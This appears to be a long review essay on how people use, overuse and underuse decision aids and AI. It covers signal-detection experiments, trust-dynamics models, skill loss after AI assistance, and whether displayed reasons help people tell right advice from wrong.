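Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured this loss in a task where they could calculate the best possible use of the aid. People looked at images made of blue and orange dots and judged which colour was more common. Each dot had a 52% chance of being one colour and a 48% chance of being the other, so the images looked much alike. A cover story presented the images as mineral samples and the aid as a chemical test. People knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and after each image they learned whether their own answer had been right. They judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, whose answer appeared before the image. The analysis covered three experiments with 36 people in each.

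In this task, *d′* measures how well someone tells orange images from blue ones, not right advice from wrong. The aid had a *d′* of 3, and the average participant working alone had about 2. The table compares what people achieved with what someone of that ability could have achieved. The last two rows are calculations.

| Way of using the aid | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working without it | 84% |
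| What people achieved with it | 90% |
| Accepting every recommendation | 93% |
| Best use of its answers | 95% |
| Best use of its answers and its evidence ratings | 96% |

The aid helped, but people would have done better still by copying it every time.

Someone who is less accurate than the aid can still improve on it, by overruling it only when the image strongly contradicts it. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later experiment of the same kind, shows how to find the right cutoff:

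*c\** = ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] ÷ *d′*

Here *p* is the chance that the image is orange, given the aid's answer, and *d′* is the person's own. If the aid answers "orange", *p* is 93%, and the best cutoff for a person with a *d′* of 2 is −1.29. The person should then answer "blue" only if the image looks more than 1.29 standard deviations to the blue side of neutral. With this cutoff, and one of +1.29 when the aid answers "blue", the person would overrule only about 1% of the aid's right answers but 39% of its wrong ones.

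Bartlett and McCarley estimated that people moved their cutoffs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The data fit equally well with another explanation, that each person may have deferred to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however clear the image was. Those shares would have to be spread almost evenly from none to all, and Bartlett and McCarley find it implausible that people would have no common tendency. Testing whether people overrule the aid mainly on clear images could help decide between the two explanations.

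In two of the three experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". People knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, so they could have followed it when the number was high and relied more on their own judgment when it was low. Yet they did no better with the numbers than without them. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have ignored the numbers to save the effort of reading and remembering them. Effort may therefore explain why people made poor use of the numbers, even if it can't explain why they overruled the aid's answers.

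People also did not do measurably better when they gained five points for each right answer and lost five for each wrong one. Bartlett and McCarley later changed how the aid displayed its judgements, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, but that didn't help either. Other experiments, including *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), have found similarly poor use of aids in more realistic tasks.

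The best possible scores in the dot task assume that the aid is no more likely to fail on images that people find hard. This was true in the experiment because the computer generated the aid's evidence separately from the dots that people saw. Outside the laboratory, an aid and its user often do badly on the same cases, which leaves less to gain by combining their judgements. But people also scored lower than they would have by accepting every recommendation, and that comparison doesn't need the assumption.

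### Better aids and larger shortfalls

*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance, yet people came closest to the best possible use of an aid with the 60% one. An aid that is right 60% of the time in a two-option task is little better than a coin toss and should get very little weight, so people's habit of giving aids too little weight happened to suit it.

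*Leaving money on the table* (2025) is the most direct test of the view so far. In this experiment, 127 people did a signal detection task with and without an aid. The reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task varied from person to person. People fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. An aid can also help most in those conditions, since people who do poorly alone gain more from good advice.

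The pattern also appears in a task closer to everyday life. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, gave students snow forecasts and asked them to decide whether to close a school, which was supposed to close for six inches or more. Following the forecasts would have led to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time. Students followed the more reliable forecasts more often, but they still made fewer correct decisions than if they had always followed them.

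In half of the rounds, the forecast was the students' only evidence about the coming snow. Overruling it seems to have offered them no benefit, except perhaps safety. Many forecasts were close to six inches, and someone who closed the school after a forecast of five may simply have been cautious. The students also had little chance to learn how good a forecaster was, because nobody told them and each forecaster made only ten predictions.

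### Algorithm aversion

People may underuse good aids because the aids' mistakes put them off. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this *algorithm aversion* in 2015. In their experiments, people chose between a statistical model and human judgement for forecasts such as how well business students would do. The model was more accurate, but people who had watched it make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. They also lost confidence in the model more readily than in a person who made similar mistakes.

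Later evidence is mixed. In 2018 the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by a small amount. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. People gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

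The results are compatible, because someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still prefer their own opinion to both. People with a decision aid usually choose between its judgement and their own, so they may underuse it without disliking algorithms. Participants in the experiments on algorithm aversion also often had to make a single choice between forecasters, whereas users of a decision aid can accept one recommendation and reject the next.

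### Four influences on dependence

In 2024, Wickens, Sargent and Walters proposed a broader model, which Pharmer and colleagues used to plan their ship experiments. It includes four influences on how much people depend on an aid: the difficulty of the problem and the aid's reliability, transparency and *degree of automation*. An aid that only diagnoses a situation, for example by warning that two ships may collide, has a lower degree of automation than one that also recommends a turn. In this model, greater dependence improves the joint result when the aid performs better than the person would alone.

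Harder problems can make people depend on an aid more or less. People may feel less sure of their own answers and rely on the aid more. But the aid is also likely to make more errors on hard problems, and people who notice those errors may trust it less and follow it less often. Which effect is stronger may depend on how easy the errors are to notice.

### The two ship-collision experiments

Pharmer and colleagues used Caskade, the aid that recommends turns to avoid another ship, to test the effects of reliability, difficulty and transparency. In the first experiment, students followed only 72% of its correct recommendations. The share was 82% for right turns, which the collision rules favour, and 61% for left turns.

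Rejecting good advice seems to have made the simulated ships less safe. The ships passed 60.7 pixels apart on average when students followed a correct turn recommendation, and 32.1 pixels apart when students rejected it. The distance was smallest, 24.3 pixels, when students rejected correct advice to turn right. Students who followed more of the advice also had higher total scores (correlation 0.62).

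That correlation is weaker evidence for the view than it seems. Caskade chose turns by the same criteria used to score the students, so agreeing with it was likely to raise their scores. Students who were good at the task may also have agreed with Caskade more often without needing its advice.

Some rejections may have been reasonable. In eight scenarios Caskade correctly advised students to stay on course, and they did so about 75% of the time. When they turned anyway, the ships passed 68.9 pixels apart instead of 32.9. The turn was unnecessary, but a cautious navigator might have preferred the wider margin.

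These students accepted more correct left-turn advice than students in an earlier study, whose version of Caskade ignored the collision rules. They also accepted fewer wrong recommendations, 68% compared with 85%. Being told about the rules may have helped them judge advice, but Pharmer and colleagues did not assign that explanation at random, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. It is also unclear whether safety improved, because Pharmer and colleagues report an improvement when they discuss the first experiment but conclude at the end of the article that passing distances were no better than in the earlier study.

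In the second experiment, Caskade's turn advice was only 75% reliable, and its errors were concentrated in harder scenarios, where a left turn and a right turn would have led to similar passing distances.

| Difficulty | Scenarios | Advice that was right | Displayed confidence | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 100% | 75–80% | 81% |
| Moderate | 11 | 73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Hard | 12 | 59% | 65–69% | 64% |

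Pharmer and colleagues expected students to depend on Caskade more when the problem was harder, but the students depended on it less. The researchers suggest that students learned from feedback that Caskade often failed on hard problems, and that the students may also have been overconfident in their own judgement. The experiment can't show that a loss of trust was responsible, because students rated their trust only once, at the end.

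Students adjusted in the right direction but not by much, as people did in the dot task. The share of correct recommendations was 41 percentage points lower in hard scenarios than in easy ones, but acceptance was only 16 points lower. The case for underuse is clearest in the easy scenarios, where students rejected about a fifth of the advice even though all of it was correct.

Only half of the students saw the confidence figures, and the display made no measurable difference to acceptance, safety or trust. Students who saw the figures accepted 76% of correct advice and 61% of wrong advice, compared with 75% and 51% for the others. The gap for wrong advice could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out that the display made students somewhat more willing to accept it.

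When Caskade was wrong, students who followed its advice passed about 57 pixels from the other ship on average, while those who rejected it passed about 21 pixels away. By this measure, following the wrong advice was safer. That is hard to explain, because Caskade's errors were supposed to be the worse choice on safety, efficiency and the rules combined, and Pharmer and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. The second experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much harm students did by accepting errors.

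### The weak link between trust and dependence

Raising people's trust in good aids may do little to correct underuse, because people who trust an aid more don't necessarily follow it much more. In a review of published experiments, Patton found an average correlation of 0.15 between people's trust ratings and their dependence. Squaring that correlation shows that trust accounts for only about 2% of the variation in dependence.

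The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from a study of six people whose correlation on another measure was −0.16, so the extremes are weak evidence. The link was stronger in the ship experiments. In the first, the correlation was 0.45, which leaves nearly 80% of the variation in compliance unexplained. In the second, it was 0.59 among students who saw the confidence figures and 0.67 among those who did not. Measuring trust only once, at the end of a session, may make the link look weaker than it is.

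Trust was more closely related to where people looked. In the studies that tracked eye movements, Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, so people who trusted the automation more tended to check it less. A campaign to raise trust could therefore reduce checking without much increasing the use of good advice.

Patton and Wickens also found that, in experiments that varied an aid's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised dependence. A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, which Short summarises, found a similar gap for transparency, with an average effect of 0.81 on trust and 0.45 on dependence. People apparently notice when an aid improves, but their trust in it rises more than their use of it. This fits the view that people underuse good aids, and suggests that failing to recognise a good aid is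 not the only reason.

### Underuse on average and acceptance of errors

Critics of this view can accept all of these findings and still worry more about overreliance. People may follow an aid less often than its reliability warrants and still accept most of its errors, as the students did in the first ship experiment. An acceptance rate that matches the aid's reliability can also hide both underuse and overreliance. In the second experiment, students accepted 74% of the advice from an aid that was correct 75% of the time, but they rejected about a quarter of the correct advice and accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

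Whether people who underuse a good aid should accept more of its advice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose an aid is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, and a person accepts 90% of its right recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. The person rejects 95 right recommendations and accepts 40 wrong ones, so underuse is the more common mistake. If training raised both acceptance rates by four percentage points, the person would accept 38 more right recommendations and two more wrong ones. The training would help if accepting a wrong recommendation does less than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

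In the dot task, wrongly rejecting the aid's advice was as bad as wrongly accepting it, so people clearly did worse by overruling the aid as often as they did. But a pilot who rejects good advice may lose only a few minutes, while one who follows a false instruction to shut down an engine may lose the aircraft.

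## What repeated use does to trust and acceptance

Repeated use of an aid could reduce overreliance and underuse or make them worse, and the four views differ on which to expect. If displayed reasons help people judge advice, people should get better at judging it with practice, whereas reasons that mainly persuade should raise acceptance from the start. People who ration effort should check advice less after a run of good advice and more after a failure. If people use good aids too little because errors put them off, a single failure should sharply reduce their dependence, and good advice should restore it only slowly.

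### Ten treasure hunts

Luo and colleagues designed their treasure-hunting game to follow trust from one round to the next. The map is a four-by-four grid that hides one bar of gold, one monster and, in some maps, at least one pit. The player can move to any unvisited square that touches a visited one, and loses 10 points for each new square. Meeting the monster loses the player 1,000 points and finding the gold earns 500, and either event ends the round. A breeze on a square means a neighbouring square holds a pit, and a stench means a neighbouring square holds the monster.

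The assistant uses these clues to work out by logic which squares can't hold a pit or the monster. Where the clues leave several possibilities open, it divides the chances equally among them. For example, a stench without a breeze rules out a pit next door but not the monster. The display then gives a neighbouring square a one-in-three chance each of holding the monster, the gold or nothing:

expected score = ⅓ × (−1,000) + ⅓ × 500 + ⅓ × 0 ≈ −167

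The display ranks the available squares by expected score, and the assistant recommends one from the top of the list.

The player can see exactly how the assistant ranks the squares, but the odds behind the ranking are rough. A square that might hold either a pit or the monster has an expected score of −150, and ruling out the pit makes it look slightly worse. If three safe squares are available, the display gives each a 50% chance of holding the gold, although there is only one gold bar.

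Each person played five maps with the display and five without it, in an order that varied between people. They believed a different assistant was helping them in each set. After each map, they rated their trust on a nine-point scale. Luo and colleagues analysed the results of 28 people, after excluding four because the game malfunctioned and two because their scores were outliers.

Trust rose over the five maps with the display, ending at about 8, but hardly changed without it, ending at about 6.8. People also accepted more recommendations with the display, but their acceptance did not change over time. It was already close to 100%, so it had little room to rise. People had practised with the assistant on four other maps, so any early change in acceptance may have happened before recording began.

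The effects of the display and time on players' scores are unclear. Luo and colleagues report that neither was significant, but for both they print *t* = 2.59 and *p* = .01, which would be significant by their own criterion. They give the same figures for the display's effect on acceptance, so this is probably a copying mistake, but readers can't check the result from the article.

The experiment also couldn't reveal overreliance because the assistant was too good. Playing alone, it earned on average 91% of what a player who could see the whole map would have earned. Players therefore had few bad recommendations to reject, and following all of its advice was close to the best policy. Luo and colleagues count the rise in trust as better calibration because this assistant deserved a high rating. But a display that raised trust in any assistant, good or bad, would have produced the same ratings.

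The results therefore fit both the view that reasons help people judge advice and the view that reasons persuade them. They fit the underuse view less well, since people accepted nearly all of a good aid's advice even without the display. These players overruled their aid less often than people in the dot task did, perhaps because working out the map's logic takes more thought than judging the colour of dots.

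Trust can also grow without any extra information. Luo and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Yang, Unhelkar, Li and Shah in which people looked for threats with an imperfect detector. Half saw only whether the detector had found a threat, and half also saw how confident it was. Trust rose in both groups. Luo and colleagues suggest that people can understand a simple threat detector from its results, but have to guess at the assistant's strategy in the treasure hunt. That is plausible, but the 2017 experiment showed people the detector's confidence rather than its reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of task difficulty.

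### How much one recommendation changes trust

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked people to rate their trust after every recommendation, so their ratings can show how trust responds to a single error, which five ratings per display can't. The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down facts about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. They then saw 40 pairs of pictures and had to pick the one in each pair that they had seen before.

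For each pair of pictures, people chose one, saw an aid's recommendation, chose again, and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
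| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The table leaves out two combinations in which people abandoned an answer that the aid agreed with, because almost nobody did that.

Wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it. Lee and Moray (1992) saw a similar pattern when people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days. Trust grew slightly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each of two pump faults. Yang and colleagues found that the pattern also holds when failures are common. Their least reliable aid was wrong 12 times in 40.

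Changes in trust also depended on more than the quality of the advice. Among people whose first answer was right, trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points when they followed wrong advice and by 3.7 when they ignored it. The aid had made the same kind of error in both cases, but trust fell less when the error did no harm. Right advice raised trust more among people who had been wrong at first than among people who already had the answer. This seems reasonable, because advice that only confirms an answer hasn't yet been useful.

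After the last pair, trust averaged 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid, a gap of 25 points between the best and the worst. If every failure had lowered trust by 4 points and every success had raised it by 1.5, that gap would have been about 43 points after 39 such changes. Trust would have held steady for an aid that was right about 73% of the time, fallen for a worse aid and kept rising for a better one. The smaller gap suggests that the changes probably varied in size, and trust may have begun to settle.

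### A model in which trust settles

Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang developed a Bayesian model that produces this settling. As Yang and colleagues describe it, trust at any moment follows a Beta distribution, a curve that describes an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1. Two numbers, *α* and *β*, determine the curve. They work like running tallies of good and bad experience, and the average of the curve is the predicted trust:

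trust = *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*)

Each right recommendation adds a weight *s* to *α*, and each wrong one adds a weight *f* to *β*. The weights can differ between people.

Imagine someone who starts with an *α* of 8 and a *β* of 2, which gives a trust of 0.80. For this person, *s* is 1 and *f* is 2, so a failure counts twice as much as a success. Two recommendations then change trust as follows:

| | *α* | *β* | Trust |
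|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
| After right advice | 9 | 2 | 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82 |
| After wrong advice | 9 | 4 | 9 ÷ 13 = 0.69 |

With more experience, the same two events matter less. Someone with tallies of 80 and 20 also starts at 0.80, but moves only to 0.802 after the right advice and 0.786 after the wrong advice.

Wrong advice would lower trust more than right advice would raise it, even if both had equal weight. With both weights at 1, right advice would raise the new user's trust from 0.80 to 0.82, and wrong advice would lower it from 0.80 to 0.73. The drop is four times the rise because a person who expects good advice learns much more when the advice is wrong than when it is right. The three-to-one difference in the picture experiment is therefore not enough to show that people overreact to errors, as the underuse view suggests they do.

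Trust that settles below the aid's actual reliability would be better evidence of overreaction. In the model, if a person counts failures double, their trust in an aid that is right 90% of the time settles at about 0.82. The ratings in the picture experiment also ended below the aids' reliabilities, but ratings and reliabilities aren't directly comparable, because a rating of 82 doesn't mean that someone expects the aid to be right 82% of the time.

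The model accounts only for how often the aid was right, although the ratings also depended on people's own answers. It also predicts trust, not dependence.

### Early errors, late errors and a changing aid

In the model, an error lowers trust more when it comes early. For the person in the example, an error after two right recommendations would lower trust from 0.83 to 0.71, while an error after twelve would lower it from 0.91 to 0.83. The order would not affect the person's final level of trust, though, if the total numbers of right and wrong recommendations were the same.

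*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) tested how the timing of an algorithm's errors affects trust and reliance. In the study, 208 people each judged 14 legal cases, both before and after seeing the algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors and soon recovered. Reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early errors, and it recovered too. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people who have built up trust in a good system become more tolerant of an occasional error.

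The quick recovery counts against a strong version of the underuse view, in which one mistake puts people off an aid for good.

In an earlier experiment in the same series, *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with help from an accurate or an inaccurate AI model, whose explanations were either human-like or not. Trust was higher in the accurate model and increased over the cases, while people's reliance on it did not decline.

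Human-like explanations raised trust in the accurate model, but not trust in general. If explanations simply persuaded people, they should have raised trust in the inaccurate model too. This gives some support to the view that explanations help people judge, though the result concerns trust in a whole model, not the ability to reject its individual mistakes.

Kahr's 2025 dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, includes a study in which people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks while the AI's performance changed. Across the dissertation's studies, people did not always adapt well to such changes. Early experiences could anchor their behaviour, so they relied on the AI too much or too little for a while.

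The running tallies would also produce slow adaptation. If a person had tallies of 80 and 20 and the aid suddenly started getting only half of its recommendations right, the person's trust would still be 0.69 after 20 more recommendations. An experienced user may therefore be slower than a newcomer to notice that an aid has got worse. Someone who suspects that the aid has changed, perhaps because of a software update, would do better to give its old record less weight.

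### What a failure does to checking

The effort-saving view is mainly about checking, which people can do less often while still accepting advice at the same rate. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded checking directly. They trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an aid gave a diagnosis, which the students could check by opening readings such as tank levels and flow rates. The simulation logged every reading they opened. The students knew the aid could be wrong and were told to check each diagnosis.

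In the second of two experiments, 88 students used the aid, which gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half of them had also seen it fail at the start. Before the final error, the aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 right diagnoses | After 20 right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
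| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

An early failure made students much less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis later: 2 out of 44 did so, compared with 9 out of 44 students who had not seen the aid fail. Among students who used the aid for the longer period, those who had seen it fail also opened more of the readings they needed to check its correct diagnoses (97.4%, compared with 92.0% for the others).

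Their trust dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its starting level, but their checking did not decline as their trust recovered. A researcher who measured only trust at the end of that period would have missed the failure's lasting effect on checking. Manzey and colleagues suggest letting people experience failures during training.

The effort-saving view correctly predicts that people check more after a failure. It also predicts that they check less again as the aid rebuilds its record, but these students did not. They were also no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after 20 right ones than after five. This counts against the idea that a good record steadily makes people complacent, although the longer period was only two hours and only 11 students made the error. By contrast, Zhang reports in a doctoral thesis on AI decision support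 that people were especially prone to overrely on an AI after repeated use. Explanations showing which features had affected the AI's recommendation did not effectively prevent this.

The first experiment fits the effort-saving view better. In it, 42 students each used one of three versions of the aid through 18 correct diagnoses. Over time, they opened fewer of the useful but nonessential readings, but still opened about 93% of the essential ones. They also checked less completely when a diagnosis was harder to verify. They opened 98% of the essential readings for the simplest faults, but completed 91% of the steps for the most complex faults, which also required them to test the system's response.

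People can open a reading without taking it in. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They had spent no longer than usual on each reading, whereas students who caught the error had slowed down. In the second experiment, five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the essential readings, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen.

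People can save mental effort by looking at the information needed to check an aid's advice without properly taking it in. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Studies that count clicks or opened documents may therefore overestimate how much people verify, especially when instructions make checking a routine.

### Dependence by choice and through lost practice

In the cases described so far, people could do the task alone but chose to follow the aid because they trusted it or wanted to save effort. People can also come to depend on an aid because they have lost the skill to do the task alone, or never had it.

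These two kinds of dependence can look the same in the usual measures. Imagine a doctor who is right in 85% of cases when working alone and uses an aid that is right in 90%. After a year of following the aid, the doctor working alone is right in only 75%. The doctor now has good reason to accept more of the aid's advice, so a rising acceptance rate could be mistaken for better calibration. Testing the doctor without the aid would reveal the loss.

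In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students worked without an aid for 40 minutes at the start and again at the end. In between, the groups that used an aid received diagnoses from it for two hours. All of these groups diagnosed faults faster at the end than at the start, perhaps because checking the aid's diagnoses had given them practice.

One version of the aid had also controlled the system during faults. Students who had used it became slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range, while those who had controlled the system themselves improved. Manzey and colleagues describe this evidence as weak, but it suggests that people lose practice in the parts of a task that an aid does for them.

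Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for a similar effect after 10 to 15 minutes with a language model. They recruited 1,222 people for three experiments, two with fractions and one with reading questions. In each, some participants could ask GPT-5 for help and the others worked alone. The researchers had given the model the correct solution to each fraction problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the model without warning and gave everyone three more questions to work on alone, any of which they could skip.

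| Final three questions | Correct, after using AI | Correct, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had been able to use the AI gave fewer correct answers in all three experiments. They also skipped more questions, though in the second experiment this difference could be due to chance.

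The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants who had the AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing everyone before the AI became available, and the difference in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to six.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group got 65% of the final questions right. People who had mainly asked for hints or clarification got 76% right, and those who had not used the AI got 89%. The three groups scored similarly on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the task.

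Missed practice may explain part of the difference. People without the AI had worked through more problems themselves and had seen the solution whenever they made a mistake. But missed practice alone would only have kept the AI users from improving. People without the AI did about as well as on their first test, while those who mainly asked the AI for answers did 11 percentage points worse than on theirs. This second group can hardly have forgotten how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour, so a loss of motivation seems more likely.

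Liu and colleagues suggest that after getting instant answers, people find unaided work slower and more tiring than before. If so, the rule for when checking is worth the effort is incomplete, because using an aid can itself make checking feel harder. But their experiments may overstate this effect for ordinary work, because participants were paid the same whether they were right or wrong and had little reason to keep trying once the AI was gone. Participants also took the final test immediately, so Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect would have lasted even a few hours.

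Other research covers longer periods of practice. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor partly prevented this harm. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) describes research by Riedl and Bogert that followed chess players over time. Whether the players improved or stagnated depended on how they used the AI's feedback.

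### Evidence from months and years of use

de Jong points out that most research on AI-assisted decisions takes place in single sessions. Even studies that set out to measure change usually cover very little time:

| Task | Amount of use | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions or reading with a language model | 5 to 12 questions | 10–15 minutes |
| Recognising pictures | 40 recommendations | About half an hour |
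| Life-support simulator, second experiment | Up to 20 right diagnoses between failures | Up to 2 hours |
| Pasteurisation plant | 60 trials | 3 days |
| Planning deliveries | 4 sessions | 2 weeks |

Manzey and colleagues note that such effects usually develop over months or years in real workplaces. A student in a two-hour experiment also knows that the researchers are watching and that the aid may be about to fail. Someone who has used an aid every working day for a year has seen far more of its advice and has other things to attend to.

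*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts who had used an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. They had come to trust the system, though they were well aware of its flaws. Inconsistencies and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted that trust by making it harder to understand and control. Improving an aid may therefore also make its users' experience with it out of date.

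The experts sometimes overrode decisions they considered correct to protect their colleagues' well-being. Laboratory researchers would probably count this as under-reliance. But an efficient delivery plan can still be hard on the driver, so a planner may have good reasons to reject it that the system doesn't account for. Those reasons may never appear in a short experiment with a single score.

Interviews can't show how often people followed right and wrong advice, or whether they could still plan well without the system. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whom Liu and colleagues cite, did measure unaided work over months, in an observational study of colonoscopy. Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI that helps find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months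 before the AI's introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

The drop is consistent with a loss of skill or attention, but the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Because the figures come from colonoscopies without the AI, they don't show whether the doctors had become more likely to accept its mistakes.

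## Whether a displayed rationale helps people tell right advice from wrong

Experience can teach people how often an aid is right, but they still have to judge each recommendation. Experiments that score people's responses to right and wrong advice separately can show whether displayed reasons help them judge it, or mainly persuade them or save them effort. Many of these experiments come from a University of Western Australia research group's series on choosing uncrewed vehicles for missions.

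### A weaker aid and a stronger one

Gegoff and colleagues gave 193 people 120 missions each. On every mission, an aid recommended one of two vehicles as Plan A, and the person had a minute to accept it or choose Plan B. The aid was 65% reliable for half the participants and 90% reliable for the others. Participants knew only that it was "reasonably" or "highly" reliable.

The experiment compared fuller reasons with sparser ones and had no group without reasons. The medium-transparency display showed which vehicle the aid rated better on travel time, risk of discovery and fuel use, with a bar for each score. The high-transparency display also showed how the aid calculated the scores, including which hazards it counted and how much it added or subtracted for each. If the aid failed to count a storm on a vehicle's path, the storm's symbol was missing from the bar.

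A hit usually means accepting right advice, but Gegoff and colleagues also required the person to judge correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. Someone who accepted Plan A when it was right but missed a mistake in the aid's figures would not score a hit. A correct rejection required only choosing Plan B when Plan A was wrong.

| | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
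| Hits, both aids | 88% | 94% |
| Correct rejections, 90% reliable aid | 67% | 65% |
| Time taken for correct decisions | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |

People scored fewer hits with the weaker aid than with the stronger one when transparency was medium, but not when it was high. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that fuller reasons helped people accept good advice from an aid with a poor record.

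The strict definition makes this conclusion less certain. High transparency makes mistakes in the aid's information easier to see, which can raise the hit rate even if people accept the same plans. The weaker aid also gave inaccurate information more often, so its users had more chances to lose a hit by missing a mistake. Gegoff and colleagues repeated the analysis on 90 missions that were the same for both aids and found the same effects or stronger ones. The mix of missions is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but part of the rise from 88% to 94% may still have come from people understanding the aid's information better, not from accepting its advice more often.

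The fuller reasons did not help people reject more wrong advice. With high transparency, people rejected 76% of the weaker aid's wrong recommendations but 65% of the stronger aid's. With medium transparency, the rejection rates for the two aids did not clearly differ.

There is only weak evidence that high transparency made people complacent about the stronger aid. That aid gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions, and its recommendation was still right on some of those. The difference between 76% and 65% is therefore at most a little over one mission per person. The statistical test of whether the effect of reliability differed between the displays was also inconclusive.

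People made correct decisions fastest when they had both the stronger aid and the fuller reasons. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people were not examining the reasons closely, which fits the effort-saving view. But people may also have looked at the reasons without understanding them, and the researchers did not track people's gaze.

### Better judgement without more errors caught

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a simpler test, in which a hit meant only choosing the right plan. In the test, 131 students each completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with full reasons. The aid was right 75% of the time, and students had 25 seconds to decide. About half also saw a confidence rating for each recommendation. The table gives the results for the students who did not see these ratings.

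| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Average *d′* | Average *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 |
| Full reasons | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 |

Over 100 missions with the basic display, the average student would reject about 11 right recommendations and accept seven wrong ones. When the display gave full reasons, the student would reject about seven right ones and still accept about seven wrong ones, so nearly all the improvement came from accepting more good advice.

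That might look like persuasion, especially since *c* fell, meaning that students became readier to accept advice. But persuasion alone would also have made them accept more errors. With the basic display, they accepted 85% of right advice and 28% of wrong advice, which gives

*d′* = *z*(85%) − *z*(28%) = 1.04 + 0.58 = 1.62

This is lower than the 1.79 in the table because the table averages each student's own *d′*. If full reasons had only made students readier to accept advice, *d′* would have stayed at 1.62 as their acceptance of right advice rose to 91%:

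*z*(wrong advice accepted) = *z*(91%) − 1.62 = −0.28

The students would then have rejected only about 61% of wrong advice, when in fact they rejected 73%. The reasons seem to have helped students tell right advice from wrong, and also to have made them more willing to accept advice in general. Both effects increased acceptance of right advice, but they cancelled each other out when the advice was wrong.

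Tatasciore and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined six of the group's experiments. On average, fuller reasons increased hits and *d′* but not correct rejections, and made people more inclined to agree with the aid. People also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more.

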